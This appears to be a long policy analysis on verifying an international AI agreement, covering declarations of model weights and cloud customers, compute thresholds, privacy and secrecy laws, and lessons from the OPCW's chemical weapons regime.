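Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration in June, more than 12 years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. OPCW inspectors were still finding suspicious equipment in November.

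Inspectors had pieced together Syria's chemical weapons program from interviews, documents and laboratory samples. Samples would not help them check declarations about AI. In Syria, buried barrels still contained a chemical warfare agent years later, and even destroyed items left remains to examine. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The cylinders were gone when inspectors arrived the following January. Syrian officials said they had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard, where inspectors saw pieces that may have come from them.

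Deleting a model leaves no physical remains for inspectors to examine, so an AI agreement should require developers to keep their training, storage and access logs from the day states sign it. Interviews would still be useful, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that their success depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A single engineer with the right access can copy a model, whereas hiding a chemical weapons program takes many accomplices.

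### The form

The table shows a suggested form, filled in for a hypothetical model. The last column gives the part the National Authority would send to the international body.

| Field | Example | Sent abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model 032, its developer, date training ended | All |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | All |
| Size | 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | File size |
| Fingerprints | One for each declared file | All |
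| Holders of full copies | The developer, a cloud provider, a government customer | Number and countries |
| Storage sites | 2 archives and 14 sites that run the model | Number, with a sealed list |
| Access | 40 employees can copy the file, each with a colleague's approval | None |
| Derived versions | 2 compressed, 6 fine-tuned, 1 distilled | All |
| Past transfers and deletions | One copy lent to a partner in 2025 and deleted in 2026 | Dates and countries |

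The training compute would follow the same counting rules as for new runs, although developers may have to estimate it for older models with poor records.

A "holder" should mean anyone who could run the model without the developer's help. Customers who only send questions to it over the internet would not count. A cloud provider may store an encrypted file that it cannot open, so the form should also have a field for who has the key. If only the developer has the key, the provider's building belongs under storage sites, but the provider is not a holder.

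Each holder should confirm its entry separately. In the example, the government customer would tell its National Authority that it has a copy of model 032, giving officials a second record to compare with the developer's.

### What counts as one model

Developers rarely have just one file per model. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, distinguishes between the weights of the pre-trained model, intermediate checkpoints (copies the developer saves partway through training) and fine-tuned versions. The 2024 US proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but that does not settle when two sets of weights count as the same model.

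A workable rule is to give each model trained from scratch its own entry and list most variants under it.

| Variant | What is different | How to declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | It has had less training | Under the original, if it had already passed the threshold |
| Compressed copy | It stores each weight less precisely | Under the original, with its own fingerprint |
| Fine-tuned version | Further training has changed the weights | Under the original, or separately if the new training exceeds 10^25 FLOP |
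| Distilled model | It has new weights, trained to imitate the original | Separately if it meets a threshold, naming the original |

Developers should declare checkpoints above the threshold as well as finished models. Suppose the developer of model 032 trained it at a steady rate for 60 days and saved a checkpoint at the end of each day. Training compute reached 10^25 FLOP on day 10, so the last 50 checkpoints are all above the threshold. The checkpoint from day 59 had more than 98% of the finished model's training and is probably about as capable. If the developer had to declare only the finished model, it could legally keep 49 other large models off the list. The developer should state how many of these checkpoints it has kept and where, and file one fingerprint for the whole set.

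A developer might make thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model for individual customers. Many of these consist of a small file of changes that works only with the original weights. The developer could report how many versions it has made of each model and list individually only those it has released or given to another holder.

### A terabyte of numbers and its fingerprint

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, two terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Copying them would not show up in satellite images or electricity meter readings, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive and a 10 Gbit/s connection can transmit it in about 13 minutes.

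Running the copy is harder to hide than storing it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them, and serving millions of people takes thousands. The chip declarations therefore help identify who could run a stolen or hidden model on a large scale, though 13 chips are far below most of the proposed thresholds.

Security can also slow copying. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. If the only connection out carried one megabit per second, enough for a modest volume of text answers, sending a terabyte through it would take about three months. Someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, so the building would need guards and searches too.

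A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code or to recover the weights from the code. The developer can therefore submit the fingerprint without handing over the model.

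An inspector who later finds a file can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the register. At a gigabyte per second, the calculation takes about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte file. A match proves the file is the declared one and existed when the developer filed the fingerprint. A developer therefore cannot use the initial declaration to reserve a place on the list for a model it has not yet trained.

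The fingerprint does not prove that the developer has declared every model, that no other copy exists, that the training figures are true, or that the chips are running the declared file. To check the last point, Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected areas of a chip to confirm that a model's weights and code are the same in testing as in training or in public use. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

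Fingerprints also don't show whether two files are related. Someone who stole model 032 could change one weight slightly, which would leave its behavior the same but give it a new fingerprint. An inspector who found the altered file could tell that the model was undeclared, because the fingerprint would match nothing in the register. Tracing it to model 032 would require comparing the two models' weights or answers.

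### The US reporting duty of 2023

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order (published on govinfo) briefly required certain AI developers to report the "ownership and possession" of their models' weights and describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them. It did not specifically require developers to report storage sites, fingerprints of the weights or the number of copies.

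The order's reporting duty would have been a poor tool for listing existing models. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. When BIS proposed its permanent rule in September 2024, it said the general threshold was above all or virtually all models in use, according to the Federal Register. The duty applied to companies that were developing such models or intended to, so a firm that bought a finished model and trained nothing seems to have had no duty to report it.

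BIS treats the answers to its 2024 survey as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well developers knew where their own weights were. After revoking the order, President Trump issued his own in June 2026. It asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before the companies share them with other trusted partners (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and reviewing new models would not produce a register of existing ones.

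### Published weights and copies in the cloud

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Listing the holders is then pointless, because the developer does not know who has copies and cannot recall them. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting such models, though it wanted the government to remain able to restrict future ones. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding is weak evidence about today's risks.

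The form for a published model can be short, giving the model's identity, training compute, fingerprints and date of publication, with "published" in place of the holders and storage sites. Inspectors who found a copy in a data center could use the fingerprints to identify it at once and move on. If the developer was in a country outside the agreement, the international body could add the entry itself from the public download. Users would not have to declare their copies, but anyone who trained one further with more than 10^25 FLOP would have to declare the result.

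The difficulty is different for models that run in the cloud, because the number of copies changes constantly. Suppose each of the 14 sites that run model 032 has 200 groups of 16 chips, and each group keeps a full copy in memory. That makes 2,800 copies at the busiest time of day and perhaps half as many at night, so inspectors would learn very little from counting them.

The developer should instead declare the sites where it allows copies and give notice before sending the model to a new one. It could leave out short-lived copies in memory at those sites but would have to list permanent files, including backups. Inspectors would then have a simple test, because a copy of model 032 at any data center not on the list would be a clear breach. The list would not reveal such copies, however, and Scher and Thiergart regard monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult because inspectors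 would first have to know about them all.

### Would the list help thieves?

A list of storage sites could help thieves find model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run, and the most likely thieves or buyers include governments that would belong to the agreement. BIS called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that, under the 2026 order, federal systems full of model details could attract attackers.

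As with the chip declarations, the addresses of the largest data centers are hardly secret, and a thief can guess that a popular model runs in several of them. Details of backup archives, security systems and the names of people with access are much more useful to an attacker. The US order required a description of security measures, but the international form should leave this out. If the agreement set security standards, inspectors could examine the measures on site.

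The developer could declare its storage sites to the international body as a sealed list. It would add a long random number to each entry and send only the entries' cryptographic fingerprints. The random numbers would prevent anyone from identifying a site by guessing entries and comparing their fingerprints with those on the list. If inspectors found model 032 at a data center, the developer would have to produce the entry for that site, and the fingerprint would show whether the site was on the original list without revealing the other entries.

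The drawback of a sealed list is that international staff could not look for omissions in advance. If they could read the list, they might notice that a developer had declared no backup archive, or that a declared site had too few chips to run the model. Only the National Authority could check a sealed list this way, which would not have helped in Assad's Syria, where the government itself was hiding chemical weapons. A sealed list still seems the better choice for the first declaration, because developers are unlikely to reveal where their archives are to a new organization that has not yet shown it can keep a secret.

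## Declaring cloud customers

A data center with 100,000 H100s would file the same capacity form whether one developer rented every chip or a thousand companies shared them. If one developer used them all for a large training run and failed to declare it, the cloud provider might be the only other firm that knew who had used the chips. Today outsiders mostly learn by luck who has used a cloud provider's chips. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reports that this became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

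### What a provider can see

Providers already collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and privacy policies to work out what providers can learn without reading a customer's data.

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be and where it connects from | Yes, much of it |
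| Chips reserved and hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are probably training a model or running one | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail (only some providers collect it) | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
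| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is making | Providers normally cannot see this |

The tenant alone also knows what the model is for and whether the work continues an earlier run elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale pre-training from inference, but reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks like inference. The hours and chip counts a provider reports are therefore much better evidence than its opinion of what the customer was doing.

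### Checking a customer, step by step

Banks must verify who their customers are and who controls them, through what are called know-your-customer checks. Microsoft suggested similar checks for AI, and Egan and Heim developed the idea into a detailed plan in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their plan, US providers would check any customer about to use as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, and report those that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The following year, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also check what developers tell the government and cut off any that break the rules.

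Adapted to a declaration system, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The provider identifies the customer and its owners. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, a tax number, the directors, and the nationality and identity number of each person who controls the company. The provider checks these against government registries.
2. It adds up the chip-hours it has billed to every account with the same ultimate parent. One chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour.
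3. It compares the total with the threshold. Some contracts state the full amount at the start, but others grow, so the provider has to keep checking.
4. It reports customers above the threshold to the National Authority, including those that look harmless.
5. It updates the report if the customer changes owners, rents many more chips or seems to be doing something other than what it said.

Chip-hours are only a rough measure of the computing done, because utilization and number format vary. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, but only 2.8 million at 50% with 8-bit numbers.

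### American rules on remote customers

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, whether or not it used AI chips. Providers would also have to report foreign customers that trained very capable models. Foreign resellers would have to run identification programs too, according to Rapa and Evans (2024) in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. The proposal did not cover American customers.

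AGORA's entry for the Department of Commerce proposal, collected in March 2025, still described it as unfinished. By then President Trump had repealed the order behind the training reports, but the identity checks probably kept their legal basis because they also rest on an order he signed in January 2021. His administration has since required customer checks case by case as a condition of access to large amounts of computing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

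A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting computing in third countries. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know the chips are going to a foreign data center that gives more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit.

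Chip sellers must therefore find out who their customers' customers are. If a data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

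BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license to export chips to a data center if a Chinese company used more than half of the data center's computing. A percentage is a poor threshold because a Chinese company could use 49,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site without triggering this requirement. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA.

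The new rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to gain authority over such services. Congress had not passed the bill by 18 November, and WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without the bill.

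Under the rule, sellers must be able to show BIS a data center's customer checks, but nobody regularly sends the government a list of customers, so the rule is not a customer declaration even if it survives. It also does not cover computing rented from data centers inside the United States.

### A customer entry and when to file it

Here is a suggested entry for a hypothetical customer, Company X. The last column separates what the provider can confirm from what it has only been told.

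| Field | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and registration number | Company X, no. 4471 | Provider checks a registry |
| Ultimate parent and controlling owners | Company P, parent code 208 | Customer's statement, checked where registries allow |
| Site and chips | Site 021, 6,000 H100s | Provider's records |
| Dates and chip-hours | 1 to 30 March, 4.32 million | Provider's bills |
| Largest group on fast links | 6,000 chips | Provider's records |
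| Apparent use | Training | Provider's judgment |
| Stated use | Pre-training a language model | Customer's statement |
| Resold to others | None | Customer's statement |

Providers could file monthly, as the November rule already requires of suppliers that use its exemption for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries. Those suppliers must report on the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users and the chips. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

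The harder choice is which customers to report.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI customer | Nobody can hide by splitting an account | The forms would mostly describe students and small businesses |
| More than 720,000 H100-hours in a month | The provider can apply it from its bills | Many of the customers reported would train nothing |
| Only customers with a declarable training run | It produces the fewest forms | The provider has to know what the customer is doing |

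Reporting every customer would be a heavy burden for small providers. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses. Reporting only declarable runs has a worse flaw, because a dishonest developer could avoid being reported by describing its training as something else.

The chip-hour trigger looks best. Its threshold of 720,000 chip-hours is what 1,000 H100s use in a 30-day month, and about a tenth of what a 10^25 FLOP run needs at 40% utilization. Even if customers rented all of Epoch's 20.2 million chips, no more than about 20,000 customers could exceed the threshold at once, and the real number must be far smaller because the biggest customers use tens of thousands of chips each. A developer could stay below the threshold by spreading a 10^25 FLOP run over about ten months, or four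 with 8-bit numbers. A second limit of 2.8 million chip-hours over any 12 months would catch most such runs.

Providers would also need some information about smaller customers to tell which accounts have the same owner. Full ownership checks could start at a tenth of the monthly threshold, or about 100 chips in constant use.

Heim and colleagues would not exempt a company's internal use of computing from the rules, so a developer that uses its own chips should file an entry on itself.

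### One customer, two providers

Suppose Company X pre-trains a model on provider A's chips in March. It then passes the weights to Company Y, which has the same parent, and Y continues training on provider B's chips in April. Both companies achieve 40% utilization.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company X | Company Y | Company P, the parent |
| Chips, for 30 days | 6,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s | |
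| Chip-hours | 4.32 million | 3.60 million | 7.92 million |
| Estimated computing | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Above 10^25 FLOP? | No | No | Yes |
| Above 720,000 chip-hours a month? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If providers reported only customers above 10^25 FLOP, neither provider would file. Under the chip-hour trigger both file, and the National Authority can add their entries together because they list the same parent company. It can then ask Company P for its run declaration. P would have to split the work among at least six providers to finish it in two months while keeping every account at or below the monthly threshold.

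Banks have long dealt with this trick. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. People began dividing their money among accounts and days to avoid these reports, and Congress made that a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers share information to detect split accounts, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict this among competitors. Reporting to a National Authority avoids the antitrust problem, though privacy and secrecy laws may limit what providers can report.

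If the providers are in different countries, neither National Authority sees the total. To calculate it, the international body would need the chip-hours and a code that both authorities use for the parent company, but not the customer's name.

### Resellers, shell companies and landlords

When a provider rents 20,000 chips to a reseller, its records show one very large customer. The reseller may have 50 customers of its own, and some of those may resell too. Each reseller should therefore file entries as if it were a provider, while the original provider marks the chips as resold so that nobody counts them twice. If a reseller is in a country outside the agreement, the provider could require the same information in its contract.

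A single dishonest member can make the chain unreliable. A customer can also be a shell company, which exists mainly to hold a contract or hide an owner. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised "substantial control" over it, according to National Law Review. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out who controlled the company. Heim and colleagues point out that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients. A cloud provider could reasonably do the same for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars on computing, but not for every account.

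A colocation landlord knows even less about its customers' computing, because it rents out only floor space and power and its tenants bring their own servers. Mondaq (2026) notes that such landlords may have assumed US export controls did not apply to them, but now need to know whose chips they house and who uses them. The landlord cannot count chip-hours, so its report could list every tenant with more than 1 MW of contracted power, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Each tenant would then report its own customers. A tenant that drew 10 MW but reported no customers and no use of its own would stand out.

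### Megaspeed and the final user

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has been under US investigation since 2024, and the public still does not know for certain who used all its chips. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. A New York Times investigation alleged that it gave Chinese companies access to them or re-exported them to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

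Of the two alleged acts, exporting the chips to China without a license would have been illegal. But renting them to Chinese companies from a data center in Malaysia was widely thought to be legal until November, when BIS announced that some such rentals had always been illegal.

In September 2024 a US official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. Officials worried that someone would ship it elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the newspaper's reporting.

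MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, but a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to the New York Times. Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement in November. Malaysia's trade minister has no plans to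 investigate the subsidiary.

Customer entries might have helped with the re-export question. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $2 billion would buy roughly 64,000 chips, enough to supply 46 million chip-hours a month. If Megaspeed had reported far fewer, officials would have had a reason to ask where the rest of the chips were. But the hours would look normal if a Chinese company were using the chips through a front company in Singapore. To find that user, officials would have to trace the front company's owners and funding.

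### Would customers move abroad?

Providers can object that customers who dislike these checks will rent from providers in countries without them. Heim and colleagues accept that their plan depends on many countries adopting it. Demand for AI chips rose in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted sales to China, which gives the objection some support. But those customers were avoiding a ban, and a company that only has to give its name and owners has much less reason to move, particularly if it needs thousands of connected chips that few providers can offer.

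An agreement among the main computing countries would also leave customers with fewer countries where they could avoid being declared. Members could copy the November rule and require chip sellers to obtain customer information from the data centers they supply in non-member countries. This would work only while members make the chips that the operators of those data centers want.

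## Privacy, data protection and secrecy laws

When a cloud provider declares a customer, it gives information to its own government, which then sends some of it to an international body. A legislature can usually remove privacy and secrecy barriers to the first step by passing a law that requires the report. The second step is harder because the data leave the country whose courts and officials protect them.

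| Law | Provider to its own government | Data leaving the country |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Allows reports on people if EU or national law requires them (Article 6) | Restricts transfers of data on people (Articles 44–49) |
| EU Data Act | No effect | Limits what cloud providers give foreign governments (Article 32) |
| US Stored Communications Act | Forbids giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies (18 U.S.C. 2702) | No direct limit on the government |
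| US Trade Secrets Act | No effect | Makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority (18 U.S.C. 1905) |
| China's Data Security Law | Firms must cooperate in security and criminal cases (Article 35) | Firms need approval to give data to foreign courts or law enforcement (Article 36) |
| China's State Secrets Law | Limits who may receive secrets | Requires official approval |

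### What a provider may tell its own government

The GDPR protects people rather than companies. Its recitals exclude a company's name, legal form and contact details, so most of a customer entry, including the chips and hours, is outside its scope. The GDPR applies to data about directors, controlling owners and researchers who rent chips in their own names. A provider can report this data to its government if EU or national law requires it to, but an order from a foreign government does not count as such a requirement. The report must contain no more personal data than it needs, so the owners' identity numbers, which Egan and Heim would have providers collect, could probably stay with the provider.

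Publishing the owners' names would be much riskier. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let the public look up who ultimately owned a company, though the authorities kept their access.

American law is a bigger obstacle at this step. The Stored Communications Act bars firms that offer computer storage or processing to the public, including most cloud providers, from voluntarily giving a customer's records to a federal or state agency. An agency can subpoena the customer's name, address, means of payment, and length and type of service. For most other records, such as how busy the chips were, it generally needs a warrant or a court order tied to a criminal investigation. A monthly report on every customer above 720,000 chip-hours fits neither procedure. The ban covers only disclosure to American agencies, so a provider could give the same records to a private company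 or, it seems, an international body.

Providers could avoid the ban by requiring customers to consent in their contracts, since consent is one of the exceptions. A new law requiring the reports would be more reliable. Customers might then argue that the reports were unreasonable searches under the Constitution, but in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions.

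In China the first step, collecting declarations from companies, should be easy because the government already has broad powers to demand data from them. It would still need a rule setting out the form of the declarations and the deadlines.

Customers with classified work make declarations difficult in every country. Amazon, for instance, runs separate cloud regions for secret and top-secret American government work. A provider may discuss such work only with officials who have the right clearance and a need to know, and the staff of a civilian National Authority may have neither. The defense ministry could report on these customers instead, but outsiders could not easily check its report.

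### What may leave the country

The GDPR treats a transfer to an international organization much like a transfer to a foreign country. A European National Authority would need a legal ground to send an owner's name to a body like the OPCW, such as a binding agreement with privacy safeguards. It could also use an exception for important public interests recognized in EU or national law, although regulators want governments to use it sparingly. These restrictions mostly do not apply if the declaration names only companies.

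The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers a different route, in which a foreign government demands data directly from the provider. If US authorities ordered an American cloud company to hand over a list of the companies using its data center in Frankfurt, the provider would have to take steps to prevent any disclosure that conflicted with EU or German law. European courts would enforce the order if it rested on an international agreement. Otherwise, the order would have to meet several conditions, including being specific and open to challenge in an American court. A standing demand to list every large customer would probably be too general.

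Providers can avoid this conflict by reporting only to the country where the chips are, as chemical plants do. The drawback is that the United States would no longer get reports directly from American companies' sites abroad.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information in company filings from public-records requests, and under trade-secret law an official who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The same protection would stop officials from sending the filings to an international body unless a law authorized it. Congress gave that authorization for chemical companies' filings in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which exempts the companies' confidential information from public-records requests but allows the government to give it to the OPCW and other member states as the treaty requires.

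China's Data Security Law requires approval before anyone in China gives data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate counts as either. The Chinese government would send declarations itself, so the question matters mainly during inspections, when a foreign inspector might ask a Chinese provider for its usage logs. The approval should therefore cover inspections as well. China's state-secrets rules are broader and can cover science, technology and the economy as well as defense.

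### What a treaty would and would not fix

Most of these conflicts would disappear if a treaty required the declarations and each member passed a law to carry it out. The law would give European providers a legal basis for the declarations, give American providers an exception to the Stored Communications Act, and let officials send the data abroad. Confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators, but they would rarely be an obstacle because they usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

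The chemical regime suggests that governments with strict secrecy laws can accept this arrangement. China filed its declaration for 2023, including its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants, two days before the March 2024 deadline, according to OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The filing date does not show whether the declaration was complete.

A political commitment, such as the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September, would not be enough because it creates no exception to either country's laws.

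A treaty also cannot override fundamental rights. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a planned agreement between the EU and Canada on airline passenger data, because parts of it allowed more use of personal data than was strictly necessary. An AI agreement that sent owners' names abroad could also be blocked unless it limited who saw them and for how long. If a country outside the agreement forbade its cloud companies to name their customers, a company from that country operating in a participating country would have to break one law or the other.

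State secrets are the hardest case because the government itself decides what to classify. A member state can promise to declare its military data centers and then classify most of the required information.

### How the OPCW protects declarations

The CWC has a Confidentiality Annex that governs how the OPCW handles members' information. Each state decides how sensitive its own data are, and OPCW guidance describes three levels of classification. The last column of the table suggests how an AI agreement could use them.

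| Level | Harm if disclosed | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a firm or the treaty | General reports on verification | Site addresses, rated power |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection plans | Chip counts, network speeds |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Site plans, samples, lists of customers with the quantity sold to each | Customers' names, places where developers store weights |

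A state may put its whole declaration at any of the three confidentiality levels. Even if it chooses none, the OPCW may not publish the data without the state's consent, and no other state can change the level.

Customer lists are on the top level because inspectors normally see them only during site visits, and the lists can stay at the site. A plant's regular declaration to the OPCW identifies domestic buyers only by type. Sending AI customers' names to an international body every month would therefore go well beyond the chemical precedent. Under the annex, staff must also store data in a form that does not directly identify the site, as far as verification allows. Inspectors must not record any sensitive information they come across that is unrelated to compliance.

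But the annex gives all members routine access to the declarations that the treaty requires, even to Highly Protected data. Copying that rule would let China and the United States see each other's chip counts. The IAEA generally does not share one state's nuclear accounts with the others, and that practice may suit AI better. The drawback is that rival governments may have the best intelligence on each other but could not compare it with the declarations.

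OPCW (2025) also withholds the name of one of the eight states that have declared chemical weapons. It calls the country only "a State Party", because that government asked the OPCW to treat the name as highly protected. The OPCW still verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles. However, outside analysts widely identify the country as South Korea.

### Delivering a secret form

To deliver a confidential document to the OPCW, an accredited diplomat makes an appointment, brings the document to the headquarters in The Hague and hands it to staff, who check the diplomat's identity card and sign for it. When a state collects a document about verification, two staff members must be present. The OPCW does not accept delivery by ordinary email, mail, courier or unsecured fax. Documents first have to reach The Hague by diplomatic pouch, which can cause delays, according to the OPCW's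 *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026).

The OPCW launched SIX, its electronic system for sending classified documents, in July 2014. By January 2025, it had 126 registered users from 66 of the 193 member states. Of the 88 states that had something to declare for 2023, 41 had used SIX to send their declarations. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain uses SIX for every declaration, and its National Authority collects the data from organizations through a secure online database.

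An AI agreement with quarterly or monthly reports could not depend on diplomats carrying papers, so members would need to accept a secure electronic system from the start. They might well distrust a system built by another member's companies. Publishing the software's code and letting each state encrypt its files on its own machines would help.

### When someone leaks

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If a staff member leaks information, the director-general can discipline the person and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the organization itself is not liable for such a breach.

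A commission of independent experts settles disputes about confidentiality under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW, disputes that the members refer to it, and disputes between two states that both choose to use it. A company cannot bring a case itself and would have to persuade its government to do so. However, American firms can sue the US government under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 for certain losses that OPCW staff cause. Cloud providers would have good reason to ask for the same right.

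Odette Melono, the OPCW's deputy director-general, reported in her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) that there was a new "OPCW OFFICIAL" label for all unclassified material, along with staff training. The commission's members were about to practice conciliation and arbitration on a fictional case. She did not mention any breaches, though the OPCW reports to its member states on confidentiality every year.

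The OPCW has faced serious incidents of attempted spying and leaking. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into its wireless network from a car parked nearby. The following year an internal assessment leaked from the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. The Douma leak did not involve company declarations, but it shows that secrecy agreements do not always stop insiders from disclosing information. A list of AI customers and sites would probably attract more spies than a list of chemical plants, so the safest approach is to send the international body only the information it needs to do its work.

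### One customer record, six ways

Suppose the two providers in the earlier example of Company P are in different countries. P's subsidiary Company X used 4.32 million chip-hours from provider A, and its subsidiary Company Y used 3.60 million from provider B. The international body wants to know whether P used more than about 7 million chip-hours in total, roughly enough for a 10^25 FLOP run.

The table follows provider A's entry. Except in the defense row, country A's National Authority sees the full record every time.

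| Design | What the international body sees | What it can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Company X, parent P, its owners, site 021, 6,000 H100s, 4.32 million hours | Nothing is lost |
| Names stay with the National Authority | Customer 1, site 021, 6,000 H100s, 4.32 million hours | Whether the same group also rents in country B |
| Shared code for the parent | Code 7F3A, site 021, 6,000 H100s, 4.32 million hours | Whether the National Authority found the real owner |
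| Code and a range | Code 7F3A, site 021, 2.8 to 7 million hours | Whether P's total is above 7 million |
| Defense customer | Site 021, government use, 6,000 H100s | What the chips did and for whom |
| Encrypted computation | "One group is above 7 million hours" | Whether each entry looks plausible |

Other member states could receive only yearly national totals, such as the number of customers above the threshold and their combined chip-hours. As with the chemical totals, these could expose a customer that is the only one above the threshold in its country.

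Keeping customers' names at the national level avoids most data-protection problems and follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of domestic buyers. The international body can still check that customers at site 021 did not use more chip-hours than the site's chips could supply. However, it cannot tell that two separate entries, each below 7 million chip-hours, are related.

The body can add the entries if both countries use the same code for Company P. They would first need to agree on how to identify the company, perhaps with its Legal Entity Identifier, a string of 20 characters that many firms already have for financial transactions. The authorities would have to disguise this identifier because it is public. Taking its cryptographic fingerprint would not work, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all the identifiers on the public list, probably within seconds,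 and look for a match. The random numbers suggested earlier for the sealed list of storage sites would not help either, because two countries that chose different numbers would produce different codes for the same company.

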